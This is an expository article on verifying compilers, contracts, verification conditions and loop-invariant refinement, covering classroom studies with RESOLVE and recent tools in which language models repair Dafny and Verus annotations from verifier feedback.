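# Checking AI-written code with contracts and an automatic program verifier

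## Contracts, verification conditions and the verifying compiler

A verifying compiler tries to prove a program correct before anyone runs it, only in the sense that the program does what its written specification requires. The programmer writes the specification alongside the code, the compiler turns both into logical formulas, and a prover looks for a proof of each formula. If the prover succeeds on all of them, the compiler accepts the code. Otherwise, the programmer gets an error message, much as they would for a misspelled variable. A proof covers every input the specification allows, while testing covers only some of them.

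Harton (2011), in *Mechanical and Modular Verification Condition Generation for Object-Based Software*, gives an example of what testing misses. Programmers had used binary search, the textbook way to find an entry in a sorted array, for decades when Joshua Bloch reported in 2006 that the usual code fails on very large arrays. The code adds two positions to find their midpoint, and the sum can exceed the largest integer the machine can store. Jon Bentley, who wrote *Programming Pearls*, had proved the algorithm correct in front of a class, but only informally, and it is easy to overlook such a limit in an informal proof.

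People built verifying compilers to check human-written code, but the compilers work the same way on code written by a language model (an AI system that produces text, including programs, in answer to a prompt). How useful the check is depends on the compiler's input.

### The contract

A contract is the specification of a single operation. *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) explains the idea with a courier in Paris. The customer must hand over a package of at most 5 kilograms, no more than 2 metres in any dimension, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours, but need not deliver a package that is too big, too heavy or unpaid. In software, the customer is the code that calls an operation, and the courier is the code that implements it. The *precondition* is what the caller must make true before the call, and most of the languages below mark it with the keyword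 `requires`. The *postcondition* is what the implementation must make true by the time it returns, and they mark it with `ensures`.

Under this division, a call that breaks the precondition is a bug in the caller, and a call that meets the precondition but ends with a broken postcondition is a bug in the implementation. Meyer concludes that an operation should not test its own precondition. The condition belongs either in the contract or in an `if` inside the body, never in both, because redundant checks add code, and more code has more bugs. Putting it in the contract strengthens the precondition, which makes the implementer's work easier and every caller's harder.

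Eiffel, the language Meyer uses, can check contracts while a program runs. A verifying compiler uses the same contracts as the premises and goals of a proof. To check an implementation, it assumes the precondition and must prove the postcondition. To check a call, it must prove the precondition and may then assume the postcondition. It doesn't use the body of the called operation to check the call, so it can check each operation separately. *Specification and Verification* (2011), a retrospective by the team behind Microsoft's Spec# language, compares this to separate compilation, because nobody has to verify the parts again after combining them.

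A caller can rely only on what an operation's contract guarantees. In *Integrated Environment for Diagnosing Verification Errors*, Christakis, Leino and colleagues give an example in which a program calls an operation `Max` on an integer and its square and then asserts that the result is the square. An integer's square is never less than the integer, but the assertion fails to verify even when the body of `Max` is correct, because the postcondition guarantees only that the result equals one of the two arguments. A stronger postcondition fixes this. The original `Max` in the example also had a bug that made it return the smaller number, and that buggy body also satisfies the weak contract.

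### From annotated code to formulas

The formulas that the compiler derives are *verification conditions*, or VCs; many papers say "proof obligations". The usual method, which goes back to Edsger Dijkstra, works backwards from the result. Take some code S and a condition Q that should hold after it. The *weakest precondition*, wp(S, Q), describes all the starting states from which S does not go wrong and, if it finishes, finishes with Q true. Leino and Schulte, in *A Verifying Compiler for a Multi-threaded Object-Oriented Language*, set out the rules for students who want to build a verifier themselves. With ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not", ⇒ for "implies" and ∀ for "for all", the rules for ordinary code come to this:

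- **Assignment:** wp(x := E, Q) is Q with E written in place of x. For i ≤ 1 to hold after `i := i + 1`, i + 1 ≤ 1 must hold before it, which means i ≤ 0.
- **Sequence:** wp(S; T, Q) = wp(S, wp(T, Q)). Work out the condition for the last statement, then use it as the goal for the statement before.
- **Conditional:** wp(if E then S else T, Q) = (E ⇒ wp(S, Q)) ∧ (¬E ⇒ wp(T, Q)). Each branch must reach Q under its own condition. (There is also a check that E has a value at all, for instance that it does not divide by zero.)
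- **Call:** wp(call P, Q) = Pre ∧ ∀v (Post ⇒ Q). Pre and Post are the contract of P, with the caller's actual arguments filled in, and v stands for the results and every variable that P may change. Where Post mentions an old value, the rule keeps that value under a separate name.

The call rule expresses Meyer's contract in logic. Leino and Schulte apply it to an operation `Inc`, which takes a number n ≥ 0 and increases a variable x by f(n), where f(n) is at least 2n. The postcondition is that x does not decrease and that `Inc` returns the old value of x. `Inc(17)` increases x by at least 34, but the caller can prove from the postcondition only that x has not decreased.

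For a whole operation, the condition to prove is Pre ⇒ wp(Body, Post). Tools generally split this into smaller VCs and link each to a line of source, so that a failure can be traced to that line. For each loop, the programmer supplies a *loop invariant*, a statement that holds before the loop starts and after every pass through its body. Because wp only covers code that finishes, verifiers separately require a termination measure, a quantity that shrinks at every pass or recursive call.

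VCs also come from the code itself. The reference manual for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, lists many such conditions. For example, every divisor must be nonzero, every array index must be within range, and every operation on bounded numbers must give a result within the same bounds. Code with no written contract can therefore still fail verification.

The verifier then passes the VCs to the prover. In many tools the prover is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which searches for values that satisfy a formula made of logic, arithmetic and a few other theories. The solver receives the negation of the VC, and if it can show that no values make the negation true, the VC holds for all values. The best-known SMT solver is Z3, which Dafny uses.

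### What the verdicts mean

"Proved" means that, for every input satisfying the precondition, the code meets its postcondition when it finishes and none of the faults the tool checks for can occur. This guarantee depends on the assumptions used in the proof. The Dafny manual warns that anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so an operation whose precondition no input can satisfy passes verification no matter what its body does. Dafny has an option that warns about such proofs.

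A "not proved" result is harder to interpret. The code may have a bug, the contract may be wrong, or the program may be correct but the prover lacks a fact that the programmer could have supplied. The Spec# team describe their verifier as sound but not complete, meaning that it is designed to catch every violation but will sometimes also report errors in correct code. According to Christakis and colleagues, most false alarms in practice come from annotations that are too weak, especially loop invariants, and few come from the theoretical limits of logic.

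A timeout gives the programmer even less information, because the prover stopped before reaching an answer and the VC may still be true. As Christakis and colleagues point out, a timeout can also hide errors elsewhere, since the prover stops searching for them. Dafny splits the work into smaller batches and tries again, which sometimes helps. For anyone deciding whether to accept the code, a timeout is equivalent to a failed proof, because in both cases there is no proof yet.

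### Swapping two integers

*Formal Reasoning Using an Iterative Approach with an Integrated Web IDE* (Kabbani, Welch and colleagues, 2015) gives a small example from a software engineering course at Clemson University, where students write programs in RESOLVE, a language that combines code and specifications. In the first exercise, the operation `Exchange` swaps two integers, I and J, by arithmetic. It has no precondition, and its postcondition is I = #J and J = #I, where # marks a variable's incoming value.

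The trick is an old one. Gumm, in *Example*, writes out the three statements, which with the names used here are:

```
I := I + J
J := I - J
I := I - J
```

In RESOLVE, `+` and `-` are operations with their own contracts, whose preconditions require the result to lie between `min_int` and `max_int`, the smallest and largest storable integers. The compiler produces eight VCs. Two come from the halves of the postcondition and six from the arithmetic, a lower and an upper bound for each of the three steps. The prover proves six of them but fails on `min_int ≤ I + J` and `I + J ≤ max_int`.

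Kabbani and colleagues leave it to the reader to see why only the first step can overflow. The assignment rule gives the answer. Push each condition back to the start of the operation, so that it speaks only of the incoming values, and the eight VCs look like this:

| Where the VCs come from | The VCs, for the incoming I and J | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `I := I + J` | min_int ≤ I + J and I + J ≤ max_int | not proved |
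| `J := I - J` | min_int ≤ I and I ≤ max_int | proved |
| `I := I - J` | min_int ≤ J and J ≤ max_int | proved |
| postcondition | J = J and I = I | proved |

The second step computes (I + J) − J, which is the old I, and the third computes the old J. Both results can be stored because the original values were, but the sum I + J from the first step may be too large. On a machine with 32-bit integers the limit is 2,147,483,647, so swapping two billion with one billion overflows at the first line.

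The students fix this by adding a precondition that keeps I + J within the bounds. The proof can assume the precondition, which supplies the two missing facts, so all eight VCs are proved. Tony Hoare remarked in *The Verifying Compiler* (2003) that many proofs fail even though the program has no error, because somebody left out a more or less obvious precondition.

The repair weakened the contract and left the code unchanged. Everyone who calls `Exchange` must now prove that the sum of their two numbers is within range, which is an odd requirement for a swap. Gumm's page also has the ordinary version with a temporary variable, which does no arithmetic and would satisfy the original contract with no precondition. Adding the precondition is the right answer to an exercise in contracts, but it is probably the wrong engineering choice, and the prover accepts both versions.

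Gumm also reports that a small verifier called NPPV proves the arithmetic version automatically, with no condition on the size of the numbers. This is consistent with the RESOLVE result, because RESOLVE generates VCs for integer bounds and Gumm's proof treats integers as unbounded. A program is always verified against the particular errors a tool checks for. In Dafny, these depend on the type used. The three lines should pass with its ordinary integers, which are unbounded, but a bounded type would bring back the bounds checks.

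### Reading a failed proof

Kabbani and colleagues put much of their effort into showing students the VCs. In the RESOLVE web environment, a button appears next to each line that produced a VC. Clicking it shows the goal and the givens, which are the facts available for proving the goal. For `Exchange`, the goal is to prove that I + J is at most `max_int`, and a student who reads the givens finds nothing that limits the sum.

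The same method can expose a bug in the code. Another exercise reverses a queue recursively by removing the first entry, reversing the rest and putting the entry back. The faulty version puts it back at the front, and one VC fails. After a few substitutions, the goal of that VC is that the entry followed by the reversed rest equals the reversed rest followed by the entry. This is false in general because order matters in a queue. The mismatch also shows the fix, which is to put the entry at the back.

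Dafny instead translates the program into an intermediate language, Boogie, derives the VCs from that and passes them to Z3. The programmer normally sees none of this and gets an error at a line of source, as from a compiler. Sometimes the message is just "assertion violation", but because Z3 works by refutation, it can often supply a counterexample, a set of values for which the condition seems to fail. In the `Max` example, with the body repaired, the debugger shows the arguments 2 and 4 and a result of 2. The repaired `Max` would never return that result, but the weak contract permits it, so the programmer knows to look at the contract. The manual advises treating counterexamples as hints, since Dafny cannot guarantee that they violate the assertion.

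RESOLVE's prover does not work by refutation and offers no counterexamples. Its users compare the goal with the givens instead. RESOLVE and Dafny differ less than this may suggest, and Kabbani and colleagues say that Dafny would have worked for most of their exercises.

### From Hoare's challenge to Verus

The idea is much older than any of these tools. By Hoare's account, Alan Turing proposed using assertions to check a large routine in 1949, John McCarthy suggested in 1963 that computers could check their own programs, and Robert Floyd combined the two ideas in 1967. James King presented a first verification system in 1969. The computers of the time were too weak for the proofs, and in his list of past challenges in computing, Hoare marks the verifying compiler as abandoned in the 1970s.

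Hoare's 2003 paper proposed taking up the verifying compiler again as a "grand challenge" that might take a thousand person-years of work. He thought most of the old obstacles had eased, because computers were faster, provers had improved enormously, and there was plenty of open-source code to practise on. In *The Verifying Compiler, a Grand Challenge for Computing Research* (2005), he hoped to see it done within fifty years of King's proposal, which left fifteen years.

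Microsoft Research started Spec# in the same year as the challenge. It extended C#, a mainstream language, with contracts, and the team decided early on that programmers should have to write specifications but never guide a proof. The compiler also turned contracts into run-time checks so that programmers would get some benefit straight away. *Specification and Verification* reports that programmers liked contracts but expected static verification to be much easier than it was, and that some were discouraged when they tried it on their own code. Boogie, the part of Spec# that lasted best, separates the source language from the formulas, and other verifiers, including Dafny, could reuse it. Rustan Leino, who had worked on Spec#, designed Dafny as a new language with verification in mind from the start.

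RESOLVE has a longer history, at Clemson, Ohio State and other universities. Sitaraman (2009), in *Integrated theorem prover in compiler*, called it in some sense a response to Hoare's challenge. The group expects well-designed specifications to produce nearly obvious VCs, so that a modest prover is enough. The prover used in the classroom exercises has fewer than 2,000 lines of Java.

*Verus* (Lattuada, Hance and colleagues, 2023) brings the method to Rust, a language for low-level systems software. Programmers write contracts and proofs in Rust itself, and the tool erases them before producing machine code. Rust strictly limits which parts of a program may change a piece of memory, and Verus relies on those limits to keep the VCs simpler. The introductory example computes Fibonacci numbers, with the precondition that the requested number must fit into 64 bits. To show that no intermediate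 step overflows, the proof must also establish that the sequence never decreases. Z3 cannot find the necessary induction here, so the programmer writes the inductive proof by hand as a recursive function.

People in the field call most of these tools "push-button", which rather stretches the word. In *Building a push-button RESOLVE verifier*, Adcock, Bronish and colleagues (2011) use it to mean that the developer supplies specifications and annotated code and then has no direct part in the verification. Verus qualifies under that definition, however much of the argument the programmer wrote down in advance. Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues (2019), who verify operating system components, use the word more strictly, for verification with no proofs on the implementation at all. Their approach requires code whose execution is bounded and a less expressive specification language. They want to avoid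 something like CertiKOS, a verified operating system kernel with 200,000 lines of proof. From here on, "push-button" has the looser and more common meaning, that nobody guides the prover while it runs.

Running the verifier is the easy part. The labour is in writing the contracts, invariants and lemmas beforehand, which a language model can do as readily as it writes code. Sitaraman pointed out in 2009 that a verifier proves code correct with respect to the stated specification, and that checking whether the specification captures what people wanted is a separate job. In the `Exchange` exercise, an instructor judged whether the new precondition was acceptable. Without such a review, what do we know about a program when a model writes the code, and perhaps the contract, and revises until the verifier reports no failed VC?

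## How students refine a loop invariant from failed proofs

Students at Clemson also revised until no VC failed, and they had to work out each revision themselves. This cycle of running the verifier, reading the failed VCs and revising is the *refinement loop*, and students spend much of it on loop invariants. They repaired the contract in `Exchange`, but in the loop exercises the instructor supplies the contract and the students have to find an invariant that lets the verifier complete the proof.

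Letting the code's author write the invariant is much safer than letting them write the contract, because the verifier checks the invariant before relying on it. Sitaraman and Weide point out in *Iteration and Loop Invariants*, their teaching slides for RESOLVE, that the verifier would be unsound without this check. With it, a bad invariant can make the verifier reject a correct program but can't make it accept a wrong one.

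### The VCs of a loop

The rules for assignments and conditionals cover code that runs once, but a loop body can run any number of times, so nobody can write a separate condition for every pass. The invariant replaces those conditions with one statement that the compiler can check by analyzing a single pass.

Take a loop with guard B (the condition for making another pass), body S and invariant I. Suppose P holds just before the loop and Q should hold after it. The compiler generates three VCs:

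- **Entry:** P ⇒ I. The invariant holds when the program reaches the loop.
- **Preservation:** I ∧ B ⇒ wp(S, I). If the invariant and the guard hold before a pass, the invariant holds again after it.
- **Exit:** I ∧ ¬B ⇒ Q. Once the guard is false, the invariant is enough to give Q.

Entry and preservation together prove by induction that I holds after any number of passes. The exit VC then establishes that, when the loop ends, I implies the result the programmer wanted.

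To show that the loop stops, the verifier also checks the termination measure, here a whole number t. *Proof Obligations in Dafny Programs*, a University of Scranton course page, requires that t be greater than zero while I and B hold, and that every pass make t smaller. A whole number can't keep shrinking and stay above zero forever, so the loop must end. In RESOLVE, the programmer writes the invariant after `maintaining` and the measure after `decreasing`. Sitaraman and Weide use a loop that moves entries from a stack S to a stack Temp. The length of S works as a measure, but the length of Temp doesn't because it grows.

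When proving the precondition of an operation called inside the loop body, the prover can assume only the invariant I and the loop condition B about the values the changing variables had at the start of the iteration. If the programmer leaves a fact about these variables out of the invariant, the prover cannot use it, even if it was obvious before the loop.

### True, inductive and sufficient invariants

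A statement can be true on every pass of every run and still fail as an invariant. Here is a small loop, for some n ≥ 0, that should finish with j = 2n:

```
i := 0
j := 0
while i < n do
    i := i + 1
    j := j + 2
end
```

The statement j ≤ 2n is true throughout, since j starts at 0 and reaches 2n only at the end, but its preservation VC fails. The VC covers every combination of values that satisfies the invariant and the guard, including combinations that no run produces. With n = 5, the invariant j ≤ 2n and the guard i < n allow i = 0 and j = 10, a state the program never reaches, and one pass from there takes j to 12, which exceeds 2n.

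An invariant that passes the entry and preservation VCs is *inductive*. Furia, Meyer and Velder (2012), in *Loop invariants*, build this into their definition, so for them j ≤ 2n is not a correct invariant of the loop at all. An invariant is *sufficient* if it also passes the exit VC. Several candidates for the same loop show how these properties come apart:

| Candidate | Entry | Preservation | Exit |
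|---|---|---|---|
| true | holds | holds | fails |
| j = 2n | fails, unless n = 0 | fails | holds |
| j ≤ 2n | holds | fails | fails |
| j = 2i | holds | holds | fails, gives only j ≥ 2n |
| j = 2i and i ≤ n | holds | holds | holds |

The candidate invariant j = 2i relates the variables correctly but doesn't bound i from above. When the loop exits, its guard is false, so i ≥ n, but the proof needs i = n. Adding i ≤ n to the invariant makes i = n follow. Each iteration preserves this bound because the loop body runs only when i < n and adds 1 to i.

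### Flip_onto, attempt by attempt

Kabbani and colleagues describe a classroom exercise in which students go through much the same list with stacks. The operation `Flip_onto` moves the entries of a stack S, one at a time, onto a stack T. RESOLVE treats a stack as a string of entries with the top entry first. The operator `o` joins two strings, and |S| is the length of S. The postcondition is T = Reverse(#S) o #T, so T ends up with the old S upside down on top of the old T. The loop pops an entry from S and pushes it onto T while D, a variable that tracks the depth of S, is not zero.

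The code is correct from the start. Only the invariant changes.

The first attempt at an invariant is `true`. This is a sensible placeholder, and it is inductive, but it carries no information, so the verification conditions (VCs) for the postcondition and for the calls to `Pop` and `Push` fail. `Pop` requires a non-empty stack, so a student who opens its VC will see the goal that the length of S is not zero. The givens include the fact that D is not zero, but the proof also needs the fact that D is the length of S, which the invariant doesn't provide.

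**Attempt 2** uses the invariant |S| = D. The verifier now proves the VC for `Pop`, but the postcondition still fails. Its goal is T' = Reverse(S) o T, where T' is the stack after the loop and S and T are the incoming stacks. This shows the student that the invariant doesn't yet relate the final T to the incoming stacks. The obvious next step is to assert that relation.

In **attempt 3**, |S| = D and T = Reverse(#S) o #T, the student has copied the postcondition into the invariant. The VC for the postcondition is now trivial to prove, since the goal is among the givens, but a VC for the invariant fails. For example, if S comes in as (1, 2, 3) and T as (9), the copied clause requires T to be (3, 2, 1, 9) before the first pass, when it is still (9). Preservation would fail too, because each push lengthens T while the right-hand side stays the same.

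**Attempt 4: |S| = D and Reverse(S) o T = Reverse(#S) o #T.** All the VCs pass. The new clause says that flipping whatever remains in S onto the current T would give the required result. With the same stacks, the right-hand side is always (3, 2, 1, 9), and the two clauses compare like this:

| Passes done | S | T | Is T = (3, 2, 1, 9)? | Reverse(S) o T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2, 3) | (9) | no | (3, 2, 1, 9) |
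| 1 | (2, 3) | (1, 9) | no | (3, 2, 1, 9) |
| 2 | (3) | (2, 1, 9) | no | (3, 2, 1, 9) |
| 3 | | (3, 2, 1, 9) | yes | (3, 2, 1, 9) |

The preservation VC covers every input, not just the one in the table. Suppose S is an entry x followed by a remainder R. Before the pass, Reverse(S) o T is Reverse(R) o (x) o T. The pass leaves R in S and puts x on top of T, which gives Reverse(R) o (x) o T again. To prove this, the prover needs a theorem about reversing a string with an extra entry and another stating that joining strings is associative. Once these theorems are in the library, the proof is just repeated substitution. Smith, Roche and colleagues work through the same step for a nearly identical loop in *Integrating Math Units and Proof Checking for Specification and Verification*.

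The clause |S| = D is needed again when the loop exits. The guard is then false, which gives D = 0, so S is empty, Reverse(S) disappears, and what remains is the postcondition. Kabbani and colleagues don't return to the verification condition for `Push`, which presumably requires room on T. The final invariant should ensure that room too, because it fixes the combined length of the two stacks, provided that the precondition of `Flip_onto` keeps that total within the limit.

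The step from the third attempt to the fourth is the hard one, and the verifier helps least with it. Students can see that the postcondition's VC, which now passes, has the goal Reverse(S) o T = Reverse(S) o T. Kabbani and colleagues hope this leads them to make the "necessary cognitive leap" to putting Reverse(S) on the left of the invariant. That seems optimistic, since an equation with identical sides is not much of a hint. The failed VC shows that the copied clause is wrong, but the student still has to come up with the right one.

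Furia and colleagues describe a loop invariant as a more general form of the postcondition that becomes the postcondition when the loop stops. A copied postcondition fails as an invariant because it describes only the end of the loop, not the earlier passes. In `Flip_onto`, S is empty at the end, so T and Reverse(S) o T are then the same string. Replacing T with Reverse(S) o T generalizes the postcondition to cover the earlier passes.

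Sitaraman and Weide teach two ways to find an invariant. In the logical approach, the student looks for a statement that, together with the false guard, implies the goal. In the tracing approach, the student writes down the variables after each pass and looks for something that doesn't change. For their stack exercise, the logical approach gives Reverse(S) o Temp = Reverse(#S), and tracing gives #S = Reverse(Temp) o S. Both are good invariants, but a pattern found by tracing one run may depend on the input the student chose.

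### A failed VC that exposes wrong code

On the screen, wrong code looks much like a weak invariant, with a VC that the prover can't prove. An example is the queue-inversion exercise, where the faulty recursive procedure puts the removed entry back at the front. Three of its VCs pass and one fails. Call the first entry E and the rest of the queue R. The failed VC then works out as follows:

1. By its contract, the recursive call turns R into Reverse(R).
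2. Putting E at the front gives (E) o Reverse(R).
3. The postcondition requires Reverse((E) o R).
4. A theorem about reversing joined strings turns that into Reverse(R) o (E).

Given the queue (1, 2), the code returns (1, 2), but the contract requires (2, 1). No annotation can make the proof succeed, because a caller can pass in (1, 2) and the program will then return the wrong result.

By contrast, values that break the failed VC for `Pop` in the first attempt at `Flip_onto` are easy to find, for instance D = 3 with S empty, but the program never reaches them. A student with a failed VC can therefore look for values that break it and check whether any run could produce them. If so, the code or the contract is wrong; otherwise, the annotations are too weak to rule those values out. Students can do this by hand for a small exercise, but for larger programs it can be hard to tell what any run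 could produce. The beginner's guide to Dafny warns that separating a real mismatch from a limit of the prover can be difficult.

Sun, Welch and Sitaraman (2021), in *F-IDEs with Features and VCs Designed to Assist Human Reasoning When Verification*, report that they kept the prover's time limit very short in RESOLVE's web environment so that students would get quick feedback, at the risk of missing some proofs. The system stops trying to prove VCs after three have failed, so a VC without a tick may not have been attempted. Sun and colleagues also found that long lists of irrelevant givens made debugging considerably harder for beginners, and their newer VC generator leaves out many of these givens.

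### What happened in class

After the introduction to invariants, Kabbani and colleagues set four assignments for which students had to write verified code. They report these results for the invariants:

| Assignment | Correct | Insufficient invariant | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing out a queue | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Copying a queue | 90% | 10% | none |
| Reversing a sequence | 60% | 30% | 10% |
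| End-user application | 30% | none | 70% |

One student's solution to the copying assignment produced 18 VCs, and the prover got through all of them in about three seconds.

The end-user application used mathematical definitions written for the assignment, and nobody had supplied the theorems about them that the prover needed. The prover therefore couldn't establish the invariants, which can happen even when a student's work is correct. Kabbani and colleagues offer this as one possible reason for the low score, along with the complexity of the assignment and its mathematics. Because the assignment was also harder, the verifier's contribution can't be measured from the drop to 30%.

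Kabbani and colleagues give no class size, number of attempts or comparison group, so their results can't show much about the refinement loop in general, either. Every percentage they report is a multiple of ten, which could come from rounding or from a very small class.

*Tool-Aided Loop Invariant Development* (Fowler, Kraemer and colleagues, 2021), a later study at Clemson, followed 272 students over three semesters, working in 105 groups of two or three. The groups received a contract and correct code for `Append`, which moves the entries of a queue Q onto the end of a queue P, and had to replace the loop invariant `true`. The answer is `P o Q = #P o #Q`. In the first semester, almost every group found it by the seventh attempt.

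Fowler and colleagues recorded about 250 attempts, of which 96 were correct. The wrong ones fall into recognizable groups, and the three VCs account for each of them:

| Wrong invariant | Attempts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| \|P\| + \|Q\| ≤ 3 (the precondition) | 21 | inductive, but not sufficient |
| \|P\| = \|#P\| + 1, or similar | 19 | false on entry |
| \|P\| + \|Q\| = \|#P\| + \|#Q\| | 17 | inductive, but not sufficient |
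| #Q = P o Q | 14 | false on entry, unless P starts empty |
| \|Q\| ≠ 0 (the guard) | 13 | false after the last pass |
| P = #P o #Q (the postcondition) | 11 | false on entry, unless Q starts empty |

Students do make the mistake in the third attempt at `Flip_onto`, though it is not the most common one. A trace starting from an empty P would suggest a pattern like the candidate #Q = P o Q. Of the wrong answers, 48% were about the sizes of the queues and ignored their contents.

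Students tended to reach the right invariant just after trying one of two wrong ones, the copied precondition or the statement that the total size stays the same. With `true` as the invariant, two VCs fail, one for the precondition of `Enqueue` inside the loop and one for the postcondition of `Append`. Either of the two wrong invariants is enough to prove that `Enqueue` has room, so only the postcondition VC still fails. Fowler and colleagues suggest that this directed the students' attention to the right place. Their explanation is plausible and fits the order of repairs in `Flip_onto`, but they didn't test it against a version of the tool with different feedback.

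A correct invariant also doesn't guarantee that students understand it. In the last semester, 43 groups explained their reasoning online, and the researchers judged that 11 explanations showed full understanding, 24 partial understanding and 8 none. There were 38 correct attempts that semester. If each came from a different group, at least three groups found the right invariant without showing any understanding in their explanations. One keyword the researchers picked out of the explanations was "guess". Three of the eight groups that showed no understanding later completed the third activity, compared with 28 of the other 35.

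Students in this study reported their own attempts, so some may be missing, and the judgement of their explanations was subjective. The exercises were also deliberately simplified by treating queues as strings, so students did not have to write the statements about "every index" that invariants for arrays usually need.

Results outside RESOLVE are less encouraging. *Experience Report* (2021) describes a course on Frama-C, a set of tools for analysing and verifying C programs. Most students could write loop annotations for small examples in class but had difficulty with the project, and the weaker ones struggled to find an invariant at all. The project also required assertions inside the code to guide the SMT solver. Students with a B had trouble writing these assertions, and students with a C could not write them.

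None of these courses compared students who used a verifier with students who didn't, but *Compiler support for learning program invariants* reports a controlled trial comparing a compiler-supported technique with the traditional way of teaching invariants. The trial found no conclusive difference in how fast or how deeply the students learned, though there were some signs that they valued the compiler's support.

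## How a language model repairs annotations from verifier output

A language model can take the student's place in the refinement loop. It gets a program, its contract and a report of the failed VCs, and it revises the annotations until the verifier reports no more failures. In pseudocode:

```
given: contract C and code P, both frozen; round limit K

A := no annotations
D := verify(C, P, A)
round := 0
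while D reports a failure and round < K do
    A := model(C, P, A, D)
    D := verify(C, P, A)
    round := round + 1
end
if D reports no failure then accept P with A
else give up
```

C is a *frozen contract*, which means that somebody fixed it before the model started and that it must come back unchanged. The code P is frozen too. The model may change only A, the proof annotations, such as loop invariants and intermediate assertions. D holds the verifier's diagnostics, and a syntax error or a timeout counts as a failure just like a failed VC. As with the students' invariants, a bad annotation can waste a round but can't get a wrong program accepted. (This assumes that A contains no statement the verifier takes on trust.)

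*Learning from Mutants* (King and Koutavas, 2026) describes a tool that repeatedly prompts a language model to repair loop invariants in Dafny programs. Each prompt starts with fixed instructions about the answer format and common failures, such as weakening a clause that fails on loop entry. It then gives the loops the model may annotate, the current invariants, the verifier's output, and the program exactly as the verifier received it, so that the line numbers in the errors match. The model answers with a list of invariants for each loop, which completely replaces its previous proposal. The tool inserts these invariants into a clean copy of the program, so the model never edits the code itself. Because Dafny checks each method separately, the tool can work through the methods one at a time, with at most five rounds for each.

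The extra rounds help some models much more than others. King and Koutavas tested small models that run on consumer hardware, using 472 programs from DafnyBench, a public collection of verified Dafny programs. Gemma-4-E4B verified 8.1% of them in one round and 16.5% in up to five. With its reasoning mode on, its success rate rose from 26.7% to 42.8%. Qwen3.5-4B started at 9.3%, slightly ahead of Gemma without reasoning, but gained only three percentage points from the extra rounds.

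The diagnostics also vary in how much they reveal. *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (2025) describes feedback that names the failed condition and gives values that break it, such as x = 1 and y = 1024 for an exit verification condition. By contrast, *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) reports that memory errors from VeriFast, a verifier for programs that manipulate memory through pointers, often don't point to the root cause, which makes repair harder for a model.

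### Four readings of a failed VC

Asking the model for better annotations presumes that the annotations are at fault. Huang, Meyer and Oriol (2026), in *Combining Tests and Proofs for Better Software Verification*, list four possible explanations for a failed proof, and the exercises in the previous sections already supply examples of the first three:

| What is wrong | Example | What would fix it |
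|---|---|---|
| the code | a queue reversal that puts the entry back at the front | putting it at the back |
| the contract | `Exchange` with no limit on I + J | a precondition |
| the annotations | `Flip_onto` with only \|S\| = D as its invariant | a clause about the stacks' contents |
| the prover is too weak | a proof that needs facts about remainders, which the prover lacks | the missing facts |

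`Exchange` could also go in the first row, because a swap with a temporary variable would have removed the failure without any precondition. So even someone who knows exactly why a VC fails may need to know what the operation is for before deciding what to change.

Because the contract and code are frozen, the model can act only on the third reading, and sometimes on the fourth by spelling out a step for the prover. If the code is wrong, the loop correctly stops after K rounds without a proof, but the same thing happens when the model fails to find an invariant for correct code.

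Benchmarks mostly avoid this problem. In the usual test, the model has to restore annotations that were removed from a program that had already passed verification. The code is therefore known to satisfy its contract, and at least one set of annotations is known to be enough for the prover. Neither is known for newly written code.

Running the program can narrow down the possible causes of a failed proof. Huang and colleagues use the example of an operation `max`, which should return the largest entry of an array. It takes the first entry as its provisional result, sets i to 2 and loops until i ≥ `a.count`, the length of the array. The verifier reports only that the postcondition may be violated. *A Failed Proof Can Yield a Useful Test* (2022) lists the possible causes of such a message: the loop's starting values, exit condition, body or invariant, or the prover itself.

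The Proof2Test tool turns the solver's counterexample into a test. The first counterexample is an array of 11,800 entries, which the tool reduces to two entries, 0 and 1. On this array, the loop ends before its first pass and `max` returns 0. The test fails when run, which confirms that the code breaks its contract. Changing the exit condition to `i > a.count` fixes the code.

A counterexample is harder to interpret when the code passes a test built from it. Huang and colleagues say the specification is then usually incomplete, but the values may also come from a state that a weak invariant allows even though the program never reaches it. *Your Proof Fails?* (2015) proposes a two-step search for C programs. The first step looks for inputs on which the code breaks its contract. If it finds none, the second looks for a called function's contract or a loop invariant that is too weak for the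 proof. If neither step finds anything, the prover is the suspected cause, though tests can always miss an input.

### Sorting failures before repair

Some repair systems diagnose an error before choosing a repair for it. *VeriStruct* (2025), a system for Verus, picks one reported error in each round and applies a repair module written for that type of error. In one case, the model had called an executable function inside a specification, which Verus forbids. The repair module gave the model this rule, and the model wrote a second version of the function for use in specifications.

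*SKILLFORGE* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) sorts Dafny failures into four kinds. Separate prompts limit the model to writing invariants when one is missing, editing the contract when the specification has a gap, and making small changes to the body when the code is faulty. After a type error, the model rewrites the body. None of the four kinds covers failures caused by a prover that is too weak.

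On 178 tasks with GPT-5.5 and up to five rounds, SkillForge produced verified programs for 91.6%, against 73.6% for a loop that only returned the error and asked for a fix. Most of this gap existed before any repair began. SkillForge drafts a contract before it writes the code, and 71.3% of its first attempts verified, compared with 58.4% for the plain loop.

The programs that failed at first give a better measure of the repair step. By the published figures, SkillForge repaired 36 of its 51 failures, and the plain loop repaired a little over a third of its own. When Liu and colleagues replaced the diagnosis with a random choice of repair, the overall rate fell by 11.8 points, so only about 15 of the 51 were repaired. A specialized repair for the wrong problem therefore seems no better than a general request to fix the error, and possibly worse.

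SkillForge also writes the contract itself from an English description and may edit it after a failure, which the pseudocode above forbids. Without the prompt that edits contracts, the overall rate drops by 6.2 points, so some of the successful repairs depend on changing the contract.

SkillForge sorts 84% of failures by matching the text of the error message, and a wrong diagnosis can lead to the wrong repair. One rule classifies "postcondition might not hold" as a gap in the specification. If the faulty `max` went through this rule, the model would next be prompted to change only the contract and leave the body alone, although the mistake is in the loop's exit condition.

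Changing the contract could even make the proof succeed. If a precondition requires the array to have exactly one entry, the faulty `max` is correct but useless. The prompt asks for a contract that stays consistent with the English description, but this step counts as a success if the program verifies. The same rule would misclassify the second attempt at `Flip_onto`, where the postcondition failed because the invariant was too weak.

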